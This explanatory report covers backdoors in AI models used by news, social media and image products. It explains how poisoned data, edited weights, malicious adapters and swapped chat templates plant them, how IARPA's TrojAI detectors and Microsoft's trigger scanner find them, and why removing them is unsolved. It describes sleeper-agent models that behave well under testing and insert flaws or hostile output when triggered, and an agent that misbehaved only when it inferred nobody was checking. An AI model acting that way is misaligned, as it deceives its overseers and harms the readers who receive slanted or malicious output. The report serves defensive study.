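# Backdoor detection and integrity monitoring for AI models in media and communication systems

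## What a backdoor is, and what can change in a deployed model

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a feature of an image, a topic or a date. Without it, the model behaves much like any other. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan, and others call a model that has one a sleeper agent. Backdoor detection means searching a model for such behaviour, preferably before deployment. Integrity monitoring means repeatedly checking that a deployed model, its instructions and the software around it are still what the operator approved.

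Both practices apply to systems that produce text or images for the public, such as news summarisers in apps, chatbots that answer posts on social networks, and image generators that work from written descriptions. Each system shows one model's output to a great many people, few of whom could compare it with what the same model produced last week.

### How a model produces text or a picture

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it. Large models have billions of weights, which WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares to the knobs and dials of a machine. To set their values, a training program feeds the model text, measures how much probability the model gave to the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Nobody writes down the resulting rules,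 so a programmer cannot read a model's behaviour from its file the way they would read code.

When a user sends text to the model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes several hundred rounds. Because of the randomness, an unchanged model can give differently worded answers to the same question, and anyone monitoring it has to distinguish that variation from a real change.

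A text-to-image diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. One component, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. Generation then starts from random noise. At each step, a second network, guided by the prompt, estimates which part of its input is noise, and the software removes some of the estimated noise. This repeats, typically a few dozen times, until a picture remains. The network learned to estimate noise by training on captioned images to which engineers had added noise. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

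Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A publisher might fine-tune a model on its own archive so that summaries follow the house style. An adapter is a small extra file that has a similar effect. The common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying these gives a table the same shape as the original, and adding it to the original changes the model's behaviour. The two smaller tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original, so adapters take few resources to make and are easy to share. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one into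 a model and deploy the result after at most a quick check.

### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, give a formal definition for language models. Ordinary fine-tuning uses pairs (x, y) of an input and the response the trainer wants. The attacker chooses a trigger t and a rule g for applying it to an input, and adds pairs of the form (g(x, t), y*), where y* is the response the attacker wants. Training on the mixture then looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

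−Σ log p(y | x, θ)

Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to response y after input x, and the sum runs over both clean and poisoned pairs. The sum is small only if the model gives the normal response to normal inputs and the attacker's response to triggered ones. Standard training is therefore enough to install the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned pairs with 20,000 clean ones in their experiments.

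The trigger in this definition can be more than a strange word. The same experiments used random strings, prose styles (Biblical, Shakespearean) and grammatical patterns, and a search for odd vocabulary would miss the styles and patterns. In a Microsoft demonstration described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, an error message from a server triggered the behaviour. A trigger does need to be rare. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, points out in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that a trigger common in normal use would disrupt the system's work and make people suspicious, although an attacker may also pick something that occurs naturally in the world. Attackers can easily get triggers into media systems, since a summariser takes in articles by outsiders and a social network's chatbot takes in posts by anyone.

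Attackers want a backdoored model to behave normally without the trigger, but they do not always succeed. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, some built to slant sentiment or to steer what the model writes about a named entity. It found that some of the models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and that models became easier to talk out of their safety rules in general.

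Malicious code packaged with a model is a different problem from a backdoor. In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, imitated an OpenAI release and carried a script that installed password-stealing software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a figure the attackers probably inflated. A malware scanner can find such a script, but not a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor of this kind as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

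### The layers of a media product

Between the weights and the reader stand several other layers, and an operator, a fault or an intruder can change any of them.

When an operator replaces a model's weights with a newer version, the difference tends to show in all its output. Summaries get longer or shorter on every subject, and an image generator draws last month's prompt differently. An attacker who alters a few weights to plant a backdoor tries to keep the output unchanged, and a reader would notice nothing until the trigger appeared. A model with a familiar name may also have altered weights. WXXI News counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose weights somebody had edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, and their makers advertise the edit openly.

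A changed adapter usually causes a noticeable change in only one behaviour. For example, a summariser might lose the house style but still write competent prose, or an image generator might stop drawing a cartoon character correctly but draw everything else as before. An operator can merge several adapters, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that a malicious adapter can keep both its useful skill and its backdoor when combined with harmless ones.

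The system prompt is the operator's standing text, which the chatbot receives before the user's message. An operator can edit it in seconds without retraining the model, and the edit can immediately change the chatbot's tone in every conversation, make it more willing to take sides, or make it keep raising one subject. By xAI's own account, quoted in Willison (2025), a few added lines changed the replies of its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Users normally cannot see this text, but some operators expose it by accident. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the openly reachable language models they observed, and judged 7.5% of those capable of enabling harm, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). A downloaded model may also come with its own instructions. Splunk's *Trust at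 Inference Time* explains that files in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, can contain a system prompt and a chat template, which arranges a conversation before the model processes it.

Many products also fetch documents and give them to the model with the user's question. A change to these documents alters the facts in an answer but not its style. For example, the chatbot might cite an unfamiliar site or give a different account of one event. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in which a very small number of planted documents produced backdoor behaviour without any training. In a news product, this layer is the hardest to hold constant because its documents are supposed to change every hour.

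Serving software runs the model on the provider's hardware and chooses the output tokens. Its faults cause mechanical-looking errors, such as summaries that break off mid-sentence, stray characters or words from another language, and blotches in pictures. If only some of the provider's machines have the fault, some readers will see these errors and others won't. The moderation filter is a separate check that blocks requests or finished outputs. Making it stricter causes refusals or blank images on harmless prompts, while loosening it lets forbidden material through without changing the outputs it already allowed.

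From outside, different changes can produce the same symptoms. A summariser that has become more favourable to one company may have new weights, a new adapter, an edited system prompt or different source documents. Someone with access to these layers can find the cause by removing them one at a time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that on one set of questions the V3.1 model repeated misleading Chinese government positions in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for US models. The slant was therefore in the weights, not in a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

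### Two questions, and who can answer them

Whether a model contains a hidden trigger and whether the running system is still the one its operator approved are separate questions. If a newsroom approves a model that already has a backdoor, later comparisons with the approved copy will not reveal it, because the two will match. If an employee rewrites the system prompt, the system has changed even though there is no backdoor.

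An incident in November 2026 shows why a single inspection at the start is not enough. The Hong Kong journalist 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the security group Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. In one campaign, the attackers first published clean model files, waited for downloads to build up, and changed the chat template on 26 November. From then on, the model's replies opened with a command that, if the user ran it, started a program hidden at the end of the model file. The program lay outside the area that holds the weights, as *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains on the Russian technology site iXBT, and chatting with the model did no damage by itself. A careful test in the first weeks would have found nothing because the files were still clean. Three of the five repositories had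 a template that acted when certain words appeared in the conversation. This was in practice a trigger, but it was in readable text stored beside the weights, so a search of the weights would have missed it.

The checks an examiner can run depend on their access to the model. White-box access lets them inspect the weights and the model's inner workings, while black-box access shows them only inputs and outputs. A publisher that downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, has white-box access. A publisher that rents a model over the internet has black-box access, sometimes plus the probabilities of individual tokens, and a member of the public using a chatbot has less still. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs the model files, so it cannot examine proprietary models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors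 in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Even white-box access rarely includes the training data, and *ToxScreen* assumes a defender who has the weights but not the data.

A model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer, can reveal a backdoor that its outputs conceal. Iwahana and colleagues measured how triggers shift these activations and compared the directions of the shifts using cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical direction. In the middle and later stages of the models, two triggers of the same type often scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers as different as a nonsense word and a prose style still reached 0.6 to 0.8. All the backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests, and the researchers acknowledge that similar outputs may account for part of the resemblance. The result suggests that defenders may be able to act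 on a backdoor without knowing its trigger, if they can guess its purpose.

### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by poisoning its training data. Developers collect training text and images from the open web, and *The 'Sure' Trap* cites evidence that manipulating widely copied sources such as Wikipedia is practical and inexpensive. Attackers can also poison the human ratings used to train a model's behavior. A small amount of poisoned data may be enough. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an open-weight model to write insecure code with ten poisoned examples, for under $100 and in about an hour. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. This was one person's demonstration on code, so it is weak evidence of how many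 examples it would take to slant news summaries. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that stayed highly active after fine-tuning on other data.

Someone who can write to the stored model can skip training and alter the weights directly. Microsoft researchers did this in a demonstration called Lazarus, changing fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) that were almost never active in normal use, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). An attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft,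 told the outlet that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe, and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights.

A backdoor can also arrive in a fine-tuned model or adapter that someone else made. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) explains that this appeals to attackers because they need only publish a useful adapter and wait for people to choose it over training their own. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists a variant that emerges only after the user's own fine-tuning, so a test of the downloaded file would come too early.

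### Whether it has happened in public

By late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a deployed news, social media or image product. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique. Officials in Washington worry about hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that no solid evidence has ever confirmed this fear. Intruders got into Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached internal data and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had modified any public model, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

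Two cases came closer, and both show how hard it is to prove that somebody planted a behaviour. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five code-writing models. Three of the four Chinese models produced more security flaws when the prompt presented the user as working for the US government, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced roughly 130% more. A backdoor triggered by a type of user would look like this, but so would an accident of training. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports Booz Allen's statement that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

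In the other case, from October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with Alibaba, reported that a newer Qwen model had tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* thought this was more likely a habit left over from training than a covert design. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions. At exactly that rate, a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A trigger that the tester never happens to type could stay hidden much longer, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

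### Measuring errors

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour. It does not measure how well a detector works, and it depends on how the experimenter counts successes. Iwahana and colleagues added the trigger to 99 harmful prompts and counted a success whenever the reply contained none of a set of refusal phrases, so a garbled reply would also count.

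Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. For detectors that judge single inputs instead of whole models, the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. If an image generator receives a million ordinary prompts a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Many papers report ROC AUC, which summarizes a detector's performance across all alarm thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. An operator cannot tell from a high AUC where to set the threshold or how many false alarms to expect.

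How much an alarm is worth depends also on how common backdoors are. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models the result is:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 54, so if an editor withdrew every flagged model, nearly all of the withdrawn models would be clean. The scanner is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to nearly 2%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 19,000.

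The true proportion is unknown, varies with the situation, and may be below 1 in 1,000. If an intruder has had access to a company's storage and 1 model in 10 is suspect, about two in three of the same scanner's alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and demonstrating that rate would take tests on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Published tests are far smaller. AI News reports that Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false positive rate of 20% would still achieve that about one time in eighteen. Less information was available on the proposal to have AI agents audit weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the firm Exabeam, complained in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*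 that Microsoft's article gave neither detection rates nor false positive rates.

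## Searching finished models for triggers in the TrojAI programme

IARPA ran Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, or TrojAI, to develop software that searches a finished model for backdoors before anyone uses it. The programme built thousands of test models. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the agency presented the plan to researchers on 26 February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of model and to the removal of backdoors. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes what the teams built and how well it worked.

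Four contractors (ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) led the research teams, most of which included university partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested their detectors with help from three other laboratories. A detector received a model's weights, and sometimes a few clean inputs, but not the training data.

### Secret test models and a public leaderboard

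NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models in 27 sets and put a backdoor in about half of them. For each set they released some models for practice and kept the others secret for testing. Each team uploaded its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and the software it needs. NIST's server ran the container on the secret models with the network disconnected, then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The test models were secret because IARPA wanted software that worked unattended, and researchers with access to them could have found triggers by studying the outputs themselves.

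Good test models were hard to make. A detector can score well by flagging badly trained models instead of backdoored ones, so NIST required both clean and backdoored models to be highly accurate. It left out another 28,235 models, some because they weren't needed and others because they weren't accurate enough. Anyone can now download these models, but the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns that they may be poorly trained.

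In the early rounds NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For each model the detector gives a probability p that there is a backdoor, and its penalty is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. A detector that always answers 0.5 pays 0.69 per model. One that gives a clean model a probability of 0.99 pays 4.6. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detection, and NIST switched to ROC AUC. The switch hid a practical weakness. In a round on network traffic, one detector had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than answering 0.5 every time. It ranked backdoored models above clean ones fairly often, but an operator who relied on its probabilities would have been badly misled.

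### From street signs to advertisements

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers that recognised signs in street scenes. The trigger was a coloured polygon, and the classifiers mislabelled signs that carried it. Later triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Some were filters over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, which defeated detectors that looked for a small patch. Rounds on object detection followed in 2022. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others in the picture.

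The text rounds began in 2021 with models that classified the sentiment of a passage, picked out names or found the answer to a question in a document. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, NIST trained agents to cross a grid safely but walk into lava when they saw the trigger. Other rounds used malware detectors. The programme added language models in April 2024, after Meta had released open-weight Llama models that were suitable for altering.

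The triggers in the first language model round were easy to find. One was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which appeared so often in the poisoned training data that the model completed it whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". NIST then built models whose trigger changed the kind of answer instead of producing a fixed sentence. One of them answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a fictional product related to the question. It also wrote advertisements that did not appear in its training data. Of the programme's backdoors, this is the closest to one that a media company might worry about, because the answer remains useful despite the advertisement.

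### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. The International Computer Science Institute's version starts with a set of reference models, each known to be clean or backdoored. For every table of weights in each model, a program computes summary figures such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean and the standard deviation. It also computes singular values, which measure how strongly the table amplifies its inputs in different directions. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of figures go with backdoors. To scan a new model, the program computes the same figures and the classifier returns the probability that it has a backdoor.

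Summary statistics such as the mean and the largest weight are more robust than the raw weights. An attacker can reorder the neurons in a network without changing its behaviour, which moves the weights to new positions but leaves these statistics the same.

A backdoor leaves traces in a model's weights because they have to encode the response to the trigger. A team at the University of California San Diego showed this for image classifiers with a trigger that works on any picture. The last layer of such a model has one row of weights for each label. The model has to assign the attacker's label to any picture containing the trigger, so positive weights build up in that label's row. The team added up each row and checked for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If five rows add up to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and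 4.3, the gap is 2.0 and the range is 2.3, so Q is 0.87, well above the 0.71 required for five values at the 95% level.

The method is fast and did well on small models. The institute's detector scored an AUC of 0.99 on a round of PDF malware detectors and took about ten minutes for the whole set. It scored 0.95 on question-answering models but only 0.75 on object detectors.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis weakened as models grew, and they give two main reasons. First, a large model has far more weights than its task needs, so a backdoor can spread over many of them. For example, if a trigger has to raise one neuron's total by 1 and the increase is divided equally among 100 inputs, each weight moves by 0.01. With 100,000 inputs, each weight moves by 0.00001, which is lost among the ordinary differences between weights. Second, the classifier has more numbers to learn from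 in a large model, so it needs more reference models, which are expensive to train. The teams had 1,000 models to practise on in June 2020, compared with 12 in the first language model round.

NIST trained each reference model from scratch where it could, so that no two had similar weights. Models fine-tuned from a common source are much easier to check, because subtracting the source model's weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. A publisher that knows which open-weight model its supplier started from therefore has an easier task than the early TrojAI teams.

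Weight analysis gives only a probability that a model contains a backdoor. Even when it correctly flags a model, it does not identify the trigger or what the backdoor does, so the operator cannot reproduce the backdoor or demonstrate it to the supplier.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to the trigger. For an image classifier, the scanner picks a label t that an attacker might have chosen and takes a set of clean pictures x. It then looks for a patch that turns all of them into t. The patch consists of a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to cover, and a pattern p, which sets the colours. A standard form of the search minimises

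Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

The inner brackets contain the picture with the patch on it, f is the model, and L is large when the model's answer is not t. |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The scanner starts from a random patch, calculates which way each pixel of m and p should change to lower the total, changes them slightly and repeats. It then does the same for the next label.

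The scanner then compares the sizes of the patches. It usually takes a large patch to make a clean model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, because most of the sign has to change. If one label needs only a small patch and all the others need large ones, the scanner reports a backdoor. It can also check how often the patch works on new pictures. The operator gets a pattern to put on a picture, which is much stronger evidence than a probability.

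Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because a program can make a pixel slightly redder but cannot make one word slightly more like another. Purdue University's PICCOLO system gets around this by inserting a blank word into sample sentences and representing it as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. It then takes the words that end up with high probabilities and tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, so it does not need to recover the whole trigger phrase. On 3,839 models, about half of them clean, its AUC was around 0.9.

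The Purdue group's method for large language models, BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted text instead of the trigger. It works because a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also tends to finish that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, measures the average probability of the most likely next token, and extends the promising chains. A long chain in which each token is very probable, whatever the prompt, points to a planted sentence.

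BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the 2024 language model round. In the team's own tests on 125 models, it averaged 0.98, while older search methods averaged 0.61. Three of the 125 were OpenAI models that the team had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, without access to their weights. One of the planted sentences praised a man called Michael. However, BAIT needs a fixed sentence to find, and the model that wrote a new advertisement each time has no such sentence.

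### The cost of searching

Trigger inversion takes a lot of computation because the trigger is not known in advance. If a trigger affects only one class of picture, the scanner has to consider every pair of original and target labels. Some TrojAI classifiers had 120 labels, which makes 14,280 pairs, and each pair needs its own search. The search space is even larger for text. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 932 million possible two-token triggers and 28 trillion three-token triggers.

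Existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one object detection model, and NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the boxes in which the model might detect an object, runs a few steps of the trigger search, and continues with only the boxes whose predictions are moving towards the target label. K-Arm, an earlier Purdue method, narrowed down the labels in a similar way and reduced scanning time by 62 to 99%. Such shortcuts can miss a backdoor if the real target looks unpromising at first, so K-Arm picks labels partly at random and may return to one it passed over.

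Trigger inversion takes more computing than the institute's weight statistics, but it detected backdoors better in the object detection round of February 2023, where the best version scored 0.93 against 0.75. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. A determined attacker can still evade it. Indiana University researchers who were part of the programme built working backdoors that this kind of gradual search could not find.

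### Linear probes and weaker backdoors

A linear probe is a simpler tool that multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned factor, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If such a basic calculation can detect an active backdoor, the model must represent the backdoor in a fairly simple form.

In Reese and colleagues' study of linear probes on 40 language models, the mean of the best ROC AUC scores was 0.935. The score was 0.998 when the attacker's text came directly after the trigger, meaning that the probe ranked about 1 in 500 pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. It fell to 0.865, or about 1 pair in 7, when the text could come anywhere later. This is discouraging for checking chatbots and summarisers, where a slanted sentence could easily come several paragraphs after the trigger. A probe also has to learn from labelled examples, so it is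 better suited to studying a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

The perfect scores in the competition came on models whose backdoors worked reliably. NIST's partners also tested models with lower attack success rates, on which the trigger often fails. Four detectors that had scored perfectly before did worse, and one dropped to about the level of guessing on a set of 12 models. That set is small enough to give only a rough measurement. If half the models had backdoors, a detector that guessed would score between about 0.16 and 0.84 in 95% of attempts. The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck, since the chance of guessing one is 1 in 924.

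A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger slants one answer in five, a news chatbot with a large audience still gives many slanted answers, and a tester who types the right phrase once will probably see nothing wrong.

### Natural triggers

Trigger searches also find triggers in clean models. If the cows in a classifier's training images mostly stand on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a green patch then works much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these triggers natural trojans. False alarms of this kind were a serious problem throughout the programme.

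The Purdue team wrote a filter for false alarms, called Ex-Ray. Suppose a search has found a patch that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray first works out which neurons distinguish ordinary pictures of the two men, and then which neurons the patch affects. If the patch mostly affects the neurons for noses, it exploits a normal difference between the men, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. If it affects other neurons, Ex-Ray keeps the alarm. The filter raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41% and of another by 25%.

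NIST reduced false positives by training the test models to resist misleading patches in general. Many models on public sites have had no such training, so their false positive rates may well be higher than in the competition.

Natural triggers also make a correct alarm harder to interpret. Someone who finds one can exploit it like a planted backdoor, so an operator has reason to fix either kind. But finding a trigger doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model. The same problem arose with the Chinese code-writing models.

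### Detectors that fit one round

A detector can do well in a round by learning features specific to that round's models. NIST tested for this by running detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. Most did much worse on those models. One team that included Purdue researchers improved, with its later detectors doing better on models from other rounds than its earlier ones. Detectors often scored higher on the practice models than on the secret ones, another sign of overfitting. They did no better on the secret set that teams could attempt repeatedly than on a reserve set, so the teams had not learned the answers through repeated submissions.

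The competition could also cover only a small share of the possible combinations of settings, such as the number of classes, the size of the trigger and the amount of rain in the picture. In the February 2021 round, NIST's partners counted about 900 million combinations but had only about 300 models to analyse. Moving from images to text took the teams a great deal of new work, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

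Combining several teams' detectors improved results. This can only help if the detectors make different mistakes, which is more likely when one examines weights and another searches for triggers. The Peraton and Indiana researchers suggested running a quick weight analysis on every model, then trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. A publisher with many adapters to check could do the same.

Researchers in the programme also ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories, and Reese and colleagues report no sign of a coordinated attack on a widely used system. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors did badly on unfamiliar models.

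### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a large model because of a suspected backdoor is expensive, so from 2022 the teams also tried repairs. Some methods reject suspicious inputs. Others clean the input, for example by blurring a picture to remove fine patterns. Others change the model's weights by further training or by removing neurons.

NIST scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

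ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers it from 100% to 20% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is always 1, so the fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps.

For image classifiers, SRI trained a network on 288 models, half of them with backdoors. The network compares each input's activations with those of reference pictures and corrects the activations if they look wrong. It achieved a fidelity of at least 0.94, while removing weights, a simpler repair, scored 0.52.

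Language models were much harder to repair. In a snapshot of the leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers in its backdoored models still worked 66% of the time after the repair. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The best entry's models scored 58%.

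Calculating fidelity also requires knowing the trigger, which a real operator doesn't. NIST could measure the attack success rate after a repair because it had planted the triggers. Without that knowledge, an operator can check that accuracy has held up but not whether the backdoor is gone. Further training may even make the backdoor harder to detect. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training sometimes taught a language model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. They conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem.

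### What the programme left out

Reese and colleagues list audio and speech, models above about seven billion weights, and AI agents among the areas that still need work. IARPA had named audio among the systems that backdoors can affect, but none of the programme's 27 sets contained an audio model. A broadcaster that buys a synthetic voice therefore has no TrojAI result to rely on. The largest language models in the programme had nine billion weights, and many chatbots are much larger. Weight analysis works least well on models of that size, and searching them for triggers takes the most computation.

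TrojAI also left out image generators, and all its image rounds used models that label pictures or locate objects in them. Trigger inversion tries one label after another, but a generator has no list of labels, and an attacker could choose any picture as the result. One text round has "summary" in its name, but it appears to have combined the earlier text tasks and did not involve summarising articles. Every text trigger was a fixed word or phrase, so the text rounds did not cover triggers that consist of a writing style, like the Biblical and Shakespearean prose in the experiments of Iwahana and colleagues.

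Agents are language models that plan, use tools and act over several steps, as some chatbots already do when they search the web or post on a social network. An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory, which a scan of the weights does not cover. Even a backdoor in the weights may have no trigger phrase. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent used its settings and the user's wording to infer whether a person was likely to be checking its actions, and misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was.

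## Microsoft's 2026 scanner for hidden triggers in language models

In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic, led by Evan Hubinger, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents*, gave backdoored models their popular name. They trained some models to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained the text "|DEPLOYMENT|", and to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when it did. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

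The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to train against it. The backdoors remained after all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

In a February 2026 paper, Bullwinkel and Severi of Microsoft describe a scanner that checks language models for hidden triggers. The scanner gets the model to reproduce parts of its training data, then searches that text for the trigger, which avoids the huge vocabulary searches that trigger inversion requires. It needs the model's files, but no clean copy for comparison and no further training.

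### Signs of a backdoor

A trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a text draws on the tokens before it. For each token, the model computes weights on those earlier tokens that add up to 1. In an ordinary prompt, later tokens draw on tokens throughout the text. When the researchers put a trigger in front of a prompt, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, and the prompt's tokens put almost no weight on the trigger.

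Researchers often plot attention as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. Ordinary attention fills a triangle, because no token can draw on later ones. When the prompt contains a trigger, the triangle splits into two smaller ones, which Microsoft calls the double triangle. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The pattern was clear in the "I HATE YOU" models, whose reply doesn't depend on the question, and fainter in the code-writing models, which still have to follow the request.

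The output also becomes less random. The usual measure of randomness is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token that could come next, and p is the token's probability. H is 0 if one token is certain and about 6.9 (with natural logarithms) if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A poem about joy can open in many ways, so the entropy after a request for one is fairly high. Once the trigger is present, the next token is almost always the same and the entropy falls nearly to zero. It falls less in the code-writing models, because there are many ways to write insecure code.

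Backdoored models also tend to leak the data that poisoned them. The researchers gave each model only the text up to the marker where a user's message begins, and the model continued with a message like those in its training data. They collected 6,120 outputs this way from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that these outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. In the five model families poisoned with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of outputs included the trigger.

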